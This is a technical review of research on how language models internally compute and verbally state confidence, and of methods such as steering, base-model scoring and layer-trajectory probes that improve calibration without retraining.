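A model can first express doubt by declining to answer. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude declines by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active for almost any user question, and familiar names switch these features off. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes when asked the same about Michael Batkin, whom it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt,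 the model named a seemingly random sport.

The circuit fails when the model has learned a name but not the fact asked about. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he didn't write, and some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. The interventions show that these features have a causal role, but the interventions often had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model decline to answer the Jordan question.

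Once a model starts to answer, other components adjust its token probabilities. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. Just before the output matrix $U$ turns the hidden state $h$ into token scores, the model divides the state by its overall size. An entropy neuron adds a vector $n$ that $U$ almost ignores. In simplified form, the scores are

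$$z=\frac{U(h+n)}{\lVert h+n\rVert}\approx\frac{Uh}{\lVert h+n\rVert}$$

The numerator hardly changes but the denominator grows, so all the scores shrink. Like raising the temperature, this makes the probabilities more even but leaves the same token most likely.

Neither discovery explains how a model produces "Confidence: 90". Entropy neurons act on the probability of whatever token comes next, and the Claude circuit controls whether the model answers at all. Several studies in 2026 examined the confidence rating directly.

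### An assessment stored next to the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or assesses its answer while processing it, stores the result and retrieves it later.

Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had given earlier, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A token can only draw on the text before it, so at the line break the model has not yet read the request for a rating. (The prompt does open by mentioning an answer the model gave before, which may hint that a check is coming.)

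The team first steered the model with the difference between its average hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this vector shifted the rating most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Adding it at the token right after the line break had no effect. This suggests that confidence information appears first at the line break and reaches the colon in later layers.

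The researchers also tested this with activation patching. They ran the model normally and saved its hidden states, then ran it again with the answer's tokens replaced by an average over other questions. This kept the model from judging the answer, and its rating fell to the lowest class. They then put back one saved hidden state at a time. Restoring the state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. Restoring the state at the colon in the late layers recovered almost all of it, which is expected because the model writes the rating at that position.

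The team wanted to rule out the possibility that the line break only carries the content of the answer, which later layers then judge. They inserted the line-break state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings had no comparable effect.

Cutting the attention links between tokens gave less clear results. When the colon could no longer attend to the question or the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. This counts against the idea that the model works out its confidence on request. With a shortened prompt, cutting the link from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. With the full prompt, the same cut had no more effect than the control, perhaps because information can also travel through the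 hundred or so tokens of instructions in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe the stored assessment as the dominant route to the rating, but not the only one.

The stored assessment contains little of the information in the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, whose hidden state produces the first answer token, left the rating unchanged. The model therefore seems to make a second assessment once the answer is written, rather than start from its token probabilities and report them badly. In this model, the rating was only slightly worse than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

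### Confidence as readiness to commit

Some information also disappears between the stored assessment and the written rating. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B check its own trivia answers. It approved 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Token probabilities could not predict which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.74), and a probe at the line break did much better (0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis). But the probe was predicting the model's later verdict, which missed two thirds of the errors.

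A model can commit to a wrong answer or withhold a correct one. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, the models decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

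If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off, its confidence will predict that decision very well even if it measures only the chance of being right, which could explain the gap. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, what remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction unrelated to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

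Linear probes on Gemma 4's hidden state after the answer gave a similar result. They predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the prompt had mentioned that decision, but predicted correctness at only about 0.66. A combination of two stated ratings and the token probability predicted correctness equally well. This is some evidence against the readout failure hypothesis, because the probes found no unreported information about correctness at the position that appears to supply the stated confidence. However, the result comes from one model on multiple-choice trivia, and the information could be elsewhere in the network.

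### Do accuracy and stated confidence lie in separate directions?

Miao and Ungar looked at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They sampled 50 answers to each question and fitted a linear probe to predict the share that were right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score correlated with this share at 0.80. (Its best fit on test questions explained 55% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74.) A second probe predicted the number the model stated when asked only to rate whether it could solve the problem.

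Miao and Ungar then compared the two probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, which would explain the readout failure.

The cosine alone is weak support for this. If $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together, the scores of two probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ correlate at

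$$\rho=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^\top\Sigma\,w_2)}}$$

The cosine between the probes' weights leaves out $\Sigma$. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the hidden state and the other reads only the second. Their weights are perpendicular, but if those two numbers correlate at 0.9, so do the probes' scores. With several thousand dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, and many different weight vectors fit the same data almost equally well. So even two probes for the *same* quantity could look unrelated if they were fitted to different questions.

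Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and repeated the comparison with ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The two sets were about as far apart as two random sets would be. Removing the accuracy directions from the hidden states left 96% to 99% of the stated-confidence probe's explanatory power, and removing the stated-confidence directions left 72% to 96% of the accuracy probe's. The best-matching combinations of the two sets correlated at no more than 0.40. These results are much better evidence than the single-direction comparison that the two signals share little linear information. But the accuracy directions explained only about a fifth to a third of the variation in accuracy, well short of the 55% above, so the tests may have missed part of the accuracy signal.

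Even if the separation is real, it may not explain the miscalibration. When a model's stated confidence barely tracks its accuracy from question to question, good probes for confidence and accuracy have to give scores that barely agree. The separation then shows that the mismatch is present inside the network, but not what causes it.

Steering provides causal evidence for the stated-confidence direction, while Miao and Ungar's evidence for the accuracy direction is correlational. Moving Llama-3.1-8B along the stated-confidence direction took its average confidence rating on mathematics problems from 45 down to 18 or up to 86, and their calibration method relies on this control.

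*Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports a causal test of a correctness direction in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Moving the hidden states along this direction changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answer but did not change its accuracy. Moving them towards "correct" lowered the endorsement rather than raising it. So a direction can predict correctness and influence confidence without the model using it as evidence that its answer is right.

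### Rating and solving in one prompt

Miao and Ungar also estimated each direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low values from the average for high ones. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine was negative in every layer and fell to −0.63. They call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort a hard problem demands as a sign that it is doing well.

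The experiment does not fully support the name. The joint prompt asks for the rating first and the solution afterwards, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the request to solve the problem or from the different wording of the prompt. The two figures also come from different layers, 21 and 15. The practical advice still seems sound, because steering the rating during joint generation made the model solve fewer problems correctly.

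The +0.26 is informative because the probe weights had suggested almost no relation between the two quantities. Kumaran found a similar dependence on method. In Gemma 4, the weights of the decision and correctness probes had a cosine of −0.01, while the directions for stated confidence and token probability, which were based on averages, had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48. In Gemma 3, the cosine between those averaged directions was about 0.80. These comparisons involve different pairs of quantities, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to base a theory on a single cosine.

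### What pushes the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a network that inflate the rating. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, both instruction-tuned, answered factual questions and then rated each answer from 0 to 99. Just before the model writes the rating, its lean towards high numbers is

$$G=\bar z_{\text{high}}-\bar z_{\text{low}}$$

where $\bar z_{\text{high}}$ is the average score of six numbers from 70 to 99, and $\bar z_{\text{low}}$ the average for six numbers from 0 to 30.

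The team took questions the model got wrong, replaced its answer with the correct one and measured $G$ again. They kept the cases in which $G$ dropped sharply and traced which connections accounted for the difference. In Qwen, 3,000 of the network's 527,743 connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect, and removing them reduced $G$ by about three quarters. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same on all three sets of questions.

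In a control experiment on Qwen, the model's confidence fell when its wrong answer was replaced, whether or not the new answer was true. For example, asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", but he was a politician. Across such questions, substituting the correct answer lowered $G$ by 8.5 on average. Substituting another wrong answer of the same kind, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.7. This suggests that the correct answer lowered confidence because it was not the one the model had given, which fits well with Kumaran's view that stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand by an answer.

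However, the finding that the inflating circuit ignores correctness is limited to the cases chosen to find that circuit. Zhao and colleagues set aside the questions on which the correct answer *raised* confidence. The same search on those questions produced ten top components, none of which were in the first top ten. The models may therefore have a separate route that responds to the truth.

To lower the ratings, the team subtracted an "overconfidence" vector from the outputs of the ten most important components. The table gives the results for Qwen at the best strength tried. The last column is the Brier score that a constant rating equal to the model's accuracy would get.

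| Test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 17% | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQOpen | 21% | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| MMLU | 63% | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

The improvement in ECE is large, but a constant confidence rating does nearly as well on the Brier score for the first two tests and better on MMLU. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from lowering the average rating, and the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones little better than before. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to graded answers, also had a lower ECE than the intervention in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report. They don't present their method as a replacement for such curves. It is mainly useful as evidence that these components cause a good part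 of the inflation.

### Certainty by default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, examined how a model comes to express doubt. They gave Qwen3-4B short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil must be in the blue one. If it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in the blue one. When the conclusion was only possible, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

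The researchers used transcoders, networks that imitate a layer's computation with a few active features at a time, much like the sparse autoencoders of Patel and colleagues. They found that certainty depended on a broad set of features that were also active when the model was unsure, while uncertainty depended on a small set of its own. Switching off the top 20 uncertainty features reduced the share of correct hedges from 99% to zero, but switching off the top 20 certainty features changed nothing. The researchers conclude that certainty is the default, and that the model sounds too sure when the uncertainty features are too weak to override it.

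Strengthening the same 20 features repaired 32 of 34 errors in the verbal format and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" format, but only 1 of 241 with numerical scores. The model gave the top score an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, and strengthening the features did not lower that probability enough. This difference between formats is further evidence that numbers and words don't express a single underlying confidence.

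The scores are harder to interpret than the words, though, because a model that is sure the story doesn't settle the matter could reasonably report a confidence of 5. The errors are failures to notice what a story leaves open, which may have little to do with doubt about facts the model has only partly learned. Since the researchers strengthened the features only on questions the model had got wrong, the repair rates don't show how often the same change would add unwarranted hedges to its other answers.

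Anthropic's account describes the opposite default, in which doubt is on until a familiar name suppresses it. The two mechanisms can coexist because they control different things. Claude's circuit controls whether the model answers a question about a person, and developers train assistants to decline some questions, while the Qwen features control how the model phrases an answer it is already writing. No one has tested both mechanisms in the same model.

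### How the accounts fit together

Most of these accounts describe different stages, and each includes an intervention that changed the model's output. The interventions leave different questions unanswered.

| Account | What the intervention changed | What it leaves open | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names suppress "can't answer" (Anthropic) | whether the model answers | any link to a stated number | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
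| Entropy neurons | how evenly the model spreads token probability | any link to a stated number | GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and others |
| Stored assessment (Kumaran and colleagues) | the rating | what the assessment measures | 7B, 24B and 27B |
| Separate directions (Miao and Ungar) | the rating, through the confidence direction | whether the model uses the accuracy direction | 7B and 8B |
| Inflating components (Zhao and colleagues) | the average rating | why ratings rank answers poorly | 3B and 7B |
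| Certainty by default (Mazzaccara and colleagues) | hedges and abstentions | why scores hardly move | 4B |

Together, these findings suggest that the signal is lost at two stages. After answering, the model forms an assessment that draws little on its token probabilities and predicts its own later choices better than whether the answer is correct. When the model writes the rating, late components push the number up, and some of the doubt in the stored assessment is lost. A fitted curve can undo an upward push like the constant offset that Villuri and colleagues found, but it can't restore information that never entered the assessment.

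The accounts differ on how much information a model holds about its own accuracy before it answers. Miao and Ungar could predict accuracy well from the prompt alone, but a probe on the last token of the question in Gemma 4 predicted correctness barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53). Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The first study included mathematics problems, which often look as hard as they are, and averaged over 50 attempts, which reduces the effect of luck. The second used multiple-choice trivia and one answer per question. A high correlation on tasks like those in the first study may partly reflect how hard the problems look, as Ghosh and colleagues found with other probes.

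It is also uncertain whether results from models of about 8 billion parameters hold for larger ones. The behavior does extend to larger models. Kumaran tested eight models, including GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and stated confidence followed commitment more than correctness in nearly every test. Models of 7, 24 and 27 billion parameters from three developers also stored an assessment after the answer. But the evidence for the near-perpendicular directions, the inflating components and the default towards certainty comes only from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether the geometry they found holds in larger models.

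An intervention that works on one model may need a new search for the right position, layer and direction on the next, and size may not be the main reason. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B are similar in size and come from the same developer, but their directions for stated confidence and token probability overlap to very different degrees. Training also matters. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, erasing the hidden state at the line break had no effect on the confidence rating, apparently because the reasoning text held the same information in many places.

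## Can the signal be brought out without retraining?

Retraining a large model is expensive and can change behavior unrelated to confidence, so developers have good reason to try simpler fixes first. The simplest is to fit a constant or a curve to a score the model already produces, like the single cut-off that fixed Qwen3-0.6B's yes-or-no answers. More complex methods change the stated confidence while the model writes it, take the score from another model, or change the rule that selects the next token. None of these methods changes the model's weights, though several need graded answers to fit small components of their own.

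### Steering the number towards a probe's estimate

Zhao and colleagues lower every rating with the same vector, which mainly corrects the average. Miao and Ungar instead choose a separate steering strength for each question.

To build the steering vector, they ask a model to rate its confidence under eleven different prompts, one of which tells it to assume that it is probably wrong. For each question, they subtract the average hidden state behind ratings below 25 from the average behind ratings above 75, and then average these differences over all questions. Question difficulty largely cancels out, because both sides of each difference concern the same question. The wording of the prompts may not, since the cautious prompts presumably produced most of the low ratings. During generation, the hidden state $h$ becomes

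$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector, scaled to the average length of a hidden state in that layer. A strength $\alpha$ of −0.5 therefore shifts the state by half its typical length, which is a large push.

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B has to solve a competition mathematics problem. This example is invented, apart from the steering curve. The first prompt asks only for a solution. Before the model writes anything, a probe reads the hidden state at the last token and estimates the model's chance of success at 0.41. Isotonic regression then corrects this estimate using a curve that never falls, fitted to held-out questions. If the model solved a third of the held-out questions with estimates near 0.41, the corrected target is 0.33.

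The second stage needs to know how strongly to steer to get a rating of 33. Miao and Ungar try strengths from −2 to 2 on validation questions and record the average confidence that the model states. For Llama on mathematics problems, part of the curve looks like this:

| Steering strength | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 18 | 29 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 71 | 86 |

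On the curve, a target of 33 corresponds to a steering strength of about −0.39. The program steers the model at this strength while the model answers a second prompt, in which it must rate its confidence without solving the problem. The program repeats this 50 times and averages the ratings. The model solves the problem in a separate pass without steering, because it had produced fewer correct solutions when it was steered while giving both a solution and a rating in one reply.

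The steering strength depends only on the target. A problem with a target of 33 gets the same downward push even if the model would have rated it at 20 without steering, which moves the rating further from the target. The curve is right on average but can be wrong for any one question.

Miao and Ungar tested the procedure on the MATH dataset. The table also gives the average distance between the rating and the share of 50 attempts that were right.

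| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

ECE fell by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, although the ratings were still about ten points off the model's accuracy on a typical question. The Brier scores fell to between 0.021 and 0.035, but they are lower than they would be under the usual definition, because Miao and Ungar compare each rating with the share of attempts that succeeded rather than with a single success or failure. If a model solves a problem half the time, a perfect forecast of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0 under their method and 0.25 under the usual one.

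### Why not show the probe's number?

If the steering works perfectly, the model states the number that the probe produced before the model started writing. An application could display that number immediately. Miao and Ungar compare the steered ratings with unsteered ones, answer probabilities and a prompting method called SteerConf, but not with the corrected probe. Steering errors should make the final number somewhat worse than the probe's, unless the model's own rating contains information that the probe missed. According to their account of the two directions, the rating contains little such information.

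The final confidence figure from steering is an average over 50 ratings, so it may not appear in any single reply. This weakens the argument that steering is preferable because the confidence comes from the model itself. Steering would be more useful if the model then acted on its stated confidence, for example by looking up an answer it had rated at 33%. Even then, the application could write the probe's number into the conversation instead.

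Steering takes considerable work. Fitting the probe requires 50 graded solutions per training question, and fitting the steering curve requires a sweep over 41 strengths. Each new question needs an extra pass to generate 50 ratings, although ratings are much shorter than solutions. The developer also needs access to the hidden states. Displaying the probe's number requires the same access and grading, but no sweep or additional generation.

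The steering results are still evidence about how models state confidence. Vectors from base models also moved the ratings of their instruction-tuned versions. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that the tuned models' overconfidence is a readout failure. But the experiment transferred only the stated-confidence direction, so it can't show that the accuracy signal survived post-training. Control was also less precise in the tuned models. Llama's tuned version stated 88 on average without steering, 86 at a strength of −0.25 and 39 at −0.50, so near a target of 60, a small error in strength changes the rating a lot.

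### Steering the wording

A displayed number doesn't change how sure the rest of the reply sounds. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the wording by adding a steering vector to the model's hidden states. To build the vector, they had a second language model rate how much doubt each answer conveyed, the complement of the decisiveness that Yona and colleagues measure. They then took the average hidden state for questions that drew the most hedged answers and subtracted the average for those that drew the most assured ones. Adding the vector made three models hedge more, and a vector built from one set of trivia questions worked almost as well on two others.

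The steering strength depends on the gap between the doubt in the model's sampled answers and the doubt in its wording:

$$\alpha=\text{clip}(u_{\text{answers}}-u_{\text{wording}},\;0,\;\alpha_{\max})$$

Here $u_{\text{answers}}$ is the semantic entropy, rescaled from 0 to 1, and "clip" keeps the result between zero and a maximum. If the answers scatter widely ($u_{\text{answers}}=0.8$) but the wording conveys little doubt ($u_{\text{wording}}=0.1$), the strength is 0.7. If the wording already conveys more doubt than the scatter indicates, the strength is zero, so the method can't remove unnecessary hedges, only add new ones.

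Ji and colleagues apply the push only when a detector predicts a hallucination. The table shows percentages of all questions, averaged over three sets of short factual questions.

| Model | Confident errors before | after | All errors after | Right answers before | after | Refusals before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
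| Mistral-7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 45.3 | 43.4 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 16.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 64.1 | 62.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |

Here a "confident error" is a wrong answer in assured wording, whatever the model's internal confidence. Confident errors fell by about 30% on average. For the smaller Llama model, they fell by 10.1 points, but about two thirds of that drop came from the model giving fewer wrong answers and refusing more often. The other 3.4 points came from wrong answers that now carried a hedge. The method works partly as a cut-off, and like a cut-off it also removes right answers, about one for every five confident errors.

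Part of the improvement doesn't depend on the vector's direction. When Ji and colleagues replaced the vector with a random one of the same size, assured errors on TriviaQA still fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real vector. On the other two datasets, the random vector reduced assured errors less than half as much as the real one. The method also works best with repeated sampling. When a probe predicted the semantic entropy from the question instead, assured errors on TriviaQA fell only to 22.3%.

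Miao and Ungar's target comes from graded answers. Ji and colleagues base theirs only on how much the model's own answers differ from each other, so their formula adds no uncertainty when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

If post-training has damaged the assistant's probabilities, the base model may still have usable ones. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, let the assistant write the answer and the base model score it. In the simpler variant, BaseCal-ReEval, the base model reads the question $x$ and the assistant's answer $y$, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's $T$ tokens:

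$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

This requires running a second model of the same size, though only to process the answer. BaseCal-Proj avoids running the second model on new questions by fitting a linear map from the assistant's last hidden state to the base model's at the same position in the same text. When the assistant answers a new question, the program passes the mapped state through the base model's output matrix to get the probabilities. The assistant still writes its answers from its original hidden states, so their quality doesn't change. Fitting the map requires questions and both models, but no answer key.

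Tan and colleagues tested assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families on four sets of free-text questions and on MMLU. Averaging their results over the 15 combinations gives:

| Confidence score | Graded answers needed | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's token probabilities | no | 0.370 |
| Assistant's P(True) | no | 0.370 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled | no | 0.357 |
| Stated confidence | no | 0.287 |
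| BaseCal-Proj | no | 0.186 |
| BaseCal-ReEval | no | 0.164 |
| Assistant's token probabilities with a fitted temperature | yes | 0.087 |

In its headline result, ReEval reduced ECE by 42.9% compared with stated confidence, the best of the other methods that need no labels. A single temperature fitted to graded answers reduced ECE further. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama's ECE was 0.246 with ReEval and 0.046 with the fitted temperature.

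The averaging in the formula may explain some of the remaining overconfidence. Suppose the base model splits "Canberra" into "Can", with probability 0.6, and "berra", which has probability 1 after "Can". The average is 0.8, but the probability of the whole word is 0.6. The theory also has a gap, because Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for why base models are calibrated concerns how often a base model's own answers agree in meaning and doesn't cover the probability it gives to another model's wording.

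Fitted temperatures are less reliable when the questions change. When Llama was calibrated on one of the four free-text datasets and tested on another, ECE rose by 0.089 on average with a fitted temperature but hardly changed with BaseCal-Proj. The published averages imply that the transferred temperature still had the lower ECE, roughly 0.15 to 0.18 compared with 0.20 for BaseCal-Proj. BaseCal's consistency is therefore attractive mainly to a developer who has no graded answers.

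It is less clear whether the base model ranks answers better. Tan and colleagues show that answers above a given confidence threshold are more accurate with BaseCal-Proj, but lowering overconfident scores leaves fewer answers above that threshold, which can raise accuracy without changing the ranking. The Brier scores are more informative. For Llama on MMLU, ReEval and the fitted temperature had similar ECEs (0.038 and 0.031), but ReEval had a much better Brier score (0.147 against 0.202). Most of that difference should reflect better separation of right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the two Brier scores were practically equal.

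BaseCal also provides evidence about how post-training affects the signal. Olmo2-7B had an ECE of 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. BaseCal-Proj brought all three below 0.06. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely remove the information behind calibration, since a linear map can recover it. This supports the view that the signal is rescaled or unreported, at least on TriviaQA. However, the map has millions of weights and learns from the base model's hidden states, so it may partly learn to imitate the base model instead of uncovering a signal that the assistant could use.

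The method needs the base model's weights, which rules out most commercial assistants, and Tan and colleagues did not test it on long answers or complex reasoning. But it improved with scale. ReEval's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.112 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant to 0.044 with the 72-billion-parameter one.

### The path through the layers

A developer who has only the assistant can still use more of its computation than the last step. A probe usually reads the hidden state at one layer, but two similar states can have different histories. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, measure how the state behind a multiple-choice answer develops. Each layer contains a component that adds a vector $m_\ell$ to the hidden state, and the running sum of these vectors traces a path. They describe the path at every layer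 with eleven geometric features (two of which turn out to be the same number), such as how sharply it turns and how directly it has travelled:

$$\frac{\lVert m_1+\dots+m_\ell\rVert}{\lVert m_1\rVert+\dots+\lVert m_\ell\rVert}$$

This ratio is 1 if every step points the same way and close to 0 if the steps cancel out. Someone who walks three kilometres east and then four north has walked seven kilometres and is five from the start, so the ratio is 5/7, or about 0.71.

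A logistic regression combines these features with the probability of the chosen letter to predict errors. Eusebi and colleagues score it by averaging the error rate over every possible cut-off, from answering only the most confident question to answering all of them, so a lower score is better. Across nine models and five tasks, the regression beat the letter's probability alone in 41 of 45 cases. The largest improvement was for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, from 50.5% to 28.7%. The median improvement was only about 3 points, and the biggest ones came where the letter's probability alone had done worst.

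Qwen2.5-14B gave about 97% confidence to each of two MMLU answers, but only one was correct. For the wrong answer, the path through the network had already turned towards its final direction in the early layers, which suggests that the answer was fixed too early. The pattern differs between tasks, though. On a summarization test, late and unusually large updates were a warning sign, while errors in reading comprehension showed up as sideways drift halfway through the network.

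These results don't yet show that the path contains more than a conventional probe could find. A probe on the hidden states of all layers did better in 21 of the 45 cases, sometimes by a wide margin. The regression was also fitted to about 8,000 graded answers per model and task, while the letter's probability was not fitted to any. A fairer comparison would use a classifier fitted to the probabilities of all four letters, which could correct for a model that favors "A" regardless of the question. Eusebi and colleagues also found that the advantage carried over to new tasks only in some cases.

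### What decoding hides

Decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, can improve a model's answers, and it can also show users when the model is unsure. Researchers often discuss both under the heading of uncertainty, but a method can improve answers without showing users any doubt.

Ordinary decoding settings tend to hide a model's uncertainty. A temperature below 1 increases the most probable token's lead over the others. Truncation then removes unlikely tokens. One common form, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The following table extends the invented probabilities for the capital of Australia.

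| Setting | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Temperature 0.3, then top-p of 0.9 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the last setting, all ten samples would be "Canberra" and self-consistency would be 1.0, even though the model is no more certain than before. Its original probabilities can still be read before the settings are applied, so an application can generate its answer with cautious settings and compute its confidence from those probabilities.

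More elaborate decoding methods also affect confidence scores. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared up to nine deterministic methods, which always give the same text for the same prompt, on trivia, summarization, translation and programming. To measure how well a score ranks outputs, the researchers rejected the most uncertain outputs first and compared the quality of the remaining outputs with what a perfect ranking would achieve. A perfect ranking scores 100.

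Contrastive search did best on average, but its advantage over greedy decoding was small. With the probability of the whole output as the score, it averaged 21.6, 24.0 and 31.4 for three models, compared with 21.0, 23.6 and 30.5 for greedy decoding. Contrastive search avoids tokens that would make the text repeat itself, and Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that this helps because repetition inflates a model's confidence.

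Two methods designed to make models more factual, DoLa and SLED, often made the confidence scores worse. DoLa favors tokens whose probability grows between the earlier layers and the last one. It cut the average token entropy of a preference-trained Llama 3 on TriviaQA from 0.80 to 0.41, and lowered that model's average ranking score from 23.6 to 19.7. A developer who adopts such a method to improve answers should not assume that an existing confidence score still works.

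The results also depended on training. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and continues the most probable ones, did better after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning lowered ranking scores on trivia but tended to raise them on translation, so Hashimoto and colleagues found that it caused no general loss of ranking ability. On programming tasks, nearly every combination scored below zero, meaning that working programs tended to receive lower confidence scores than broken ones. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, but the small differences between the better methods suggest that changing the decoding method alone won't produce a strong confidence score.

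### Looking for alternatives in earlier layers

Temperature can only adjust the probabilities of the alternatives left in the last layer, and reinforcement learning can leave very few. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the two most probable tokens hold more than 99% of the probability on average. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, found that raising the temperature no longer helped such models find a right answer in several attempts, although it had helped earlier models. They tested temperatures only up to 0.6, because higher ones could make the models loop endlessly.

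Latent Exploration Decoding takes alternatives from earlier layers. It passes the hidden states of the last several layers through the output matrix, which gives one set of token probabilities per layer. It keeps only the last layer's leading candidates and adds up their probabilities layer by layer, starting from the last layer and working backward. Each added layer gives a new set of running totals, and the method uses the set with the highest entropy.

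For example, suppose the last layer gives "actually" 0.95 and "wait" 0.05, the layer before it gives them 0.40 and 0.30, and the one before that 0.10 and 0.20. The remaining probability in the earlier layers goes to tokens that the program ignores. After rescaling, the share of "wait" is 0.05 for the last layer alone, 0.21 for the last two and 0.28 for all three, so the program samples from the distribution for all three. In one real case, choosing "wait" over "actually" led the model to re-examine a competition problem and solve it.

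The method explores while the model is reasoning but not while it writes the final answer, and it relies on the last layer wherever that layer is confident. Across five models and six benchmarks, it raised the share of problems solved on one attempt by 0.61 percentage points and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.03 points. These gains are small, but the method requires no training and very little extra computation.

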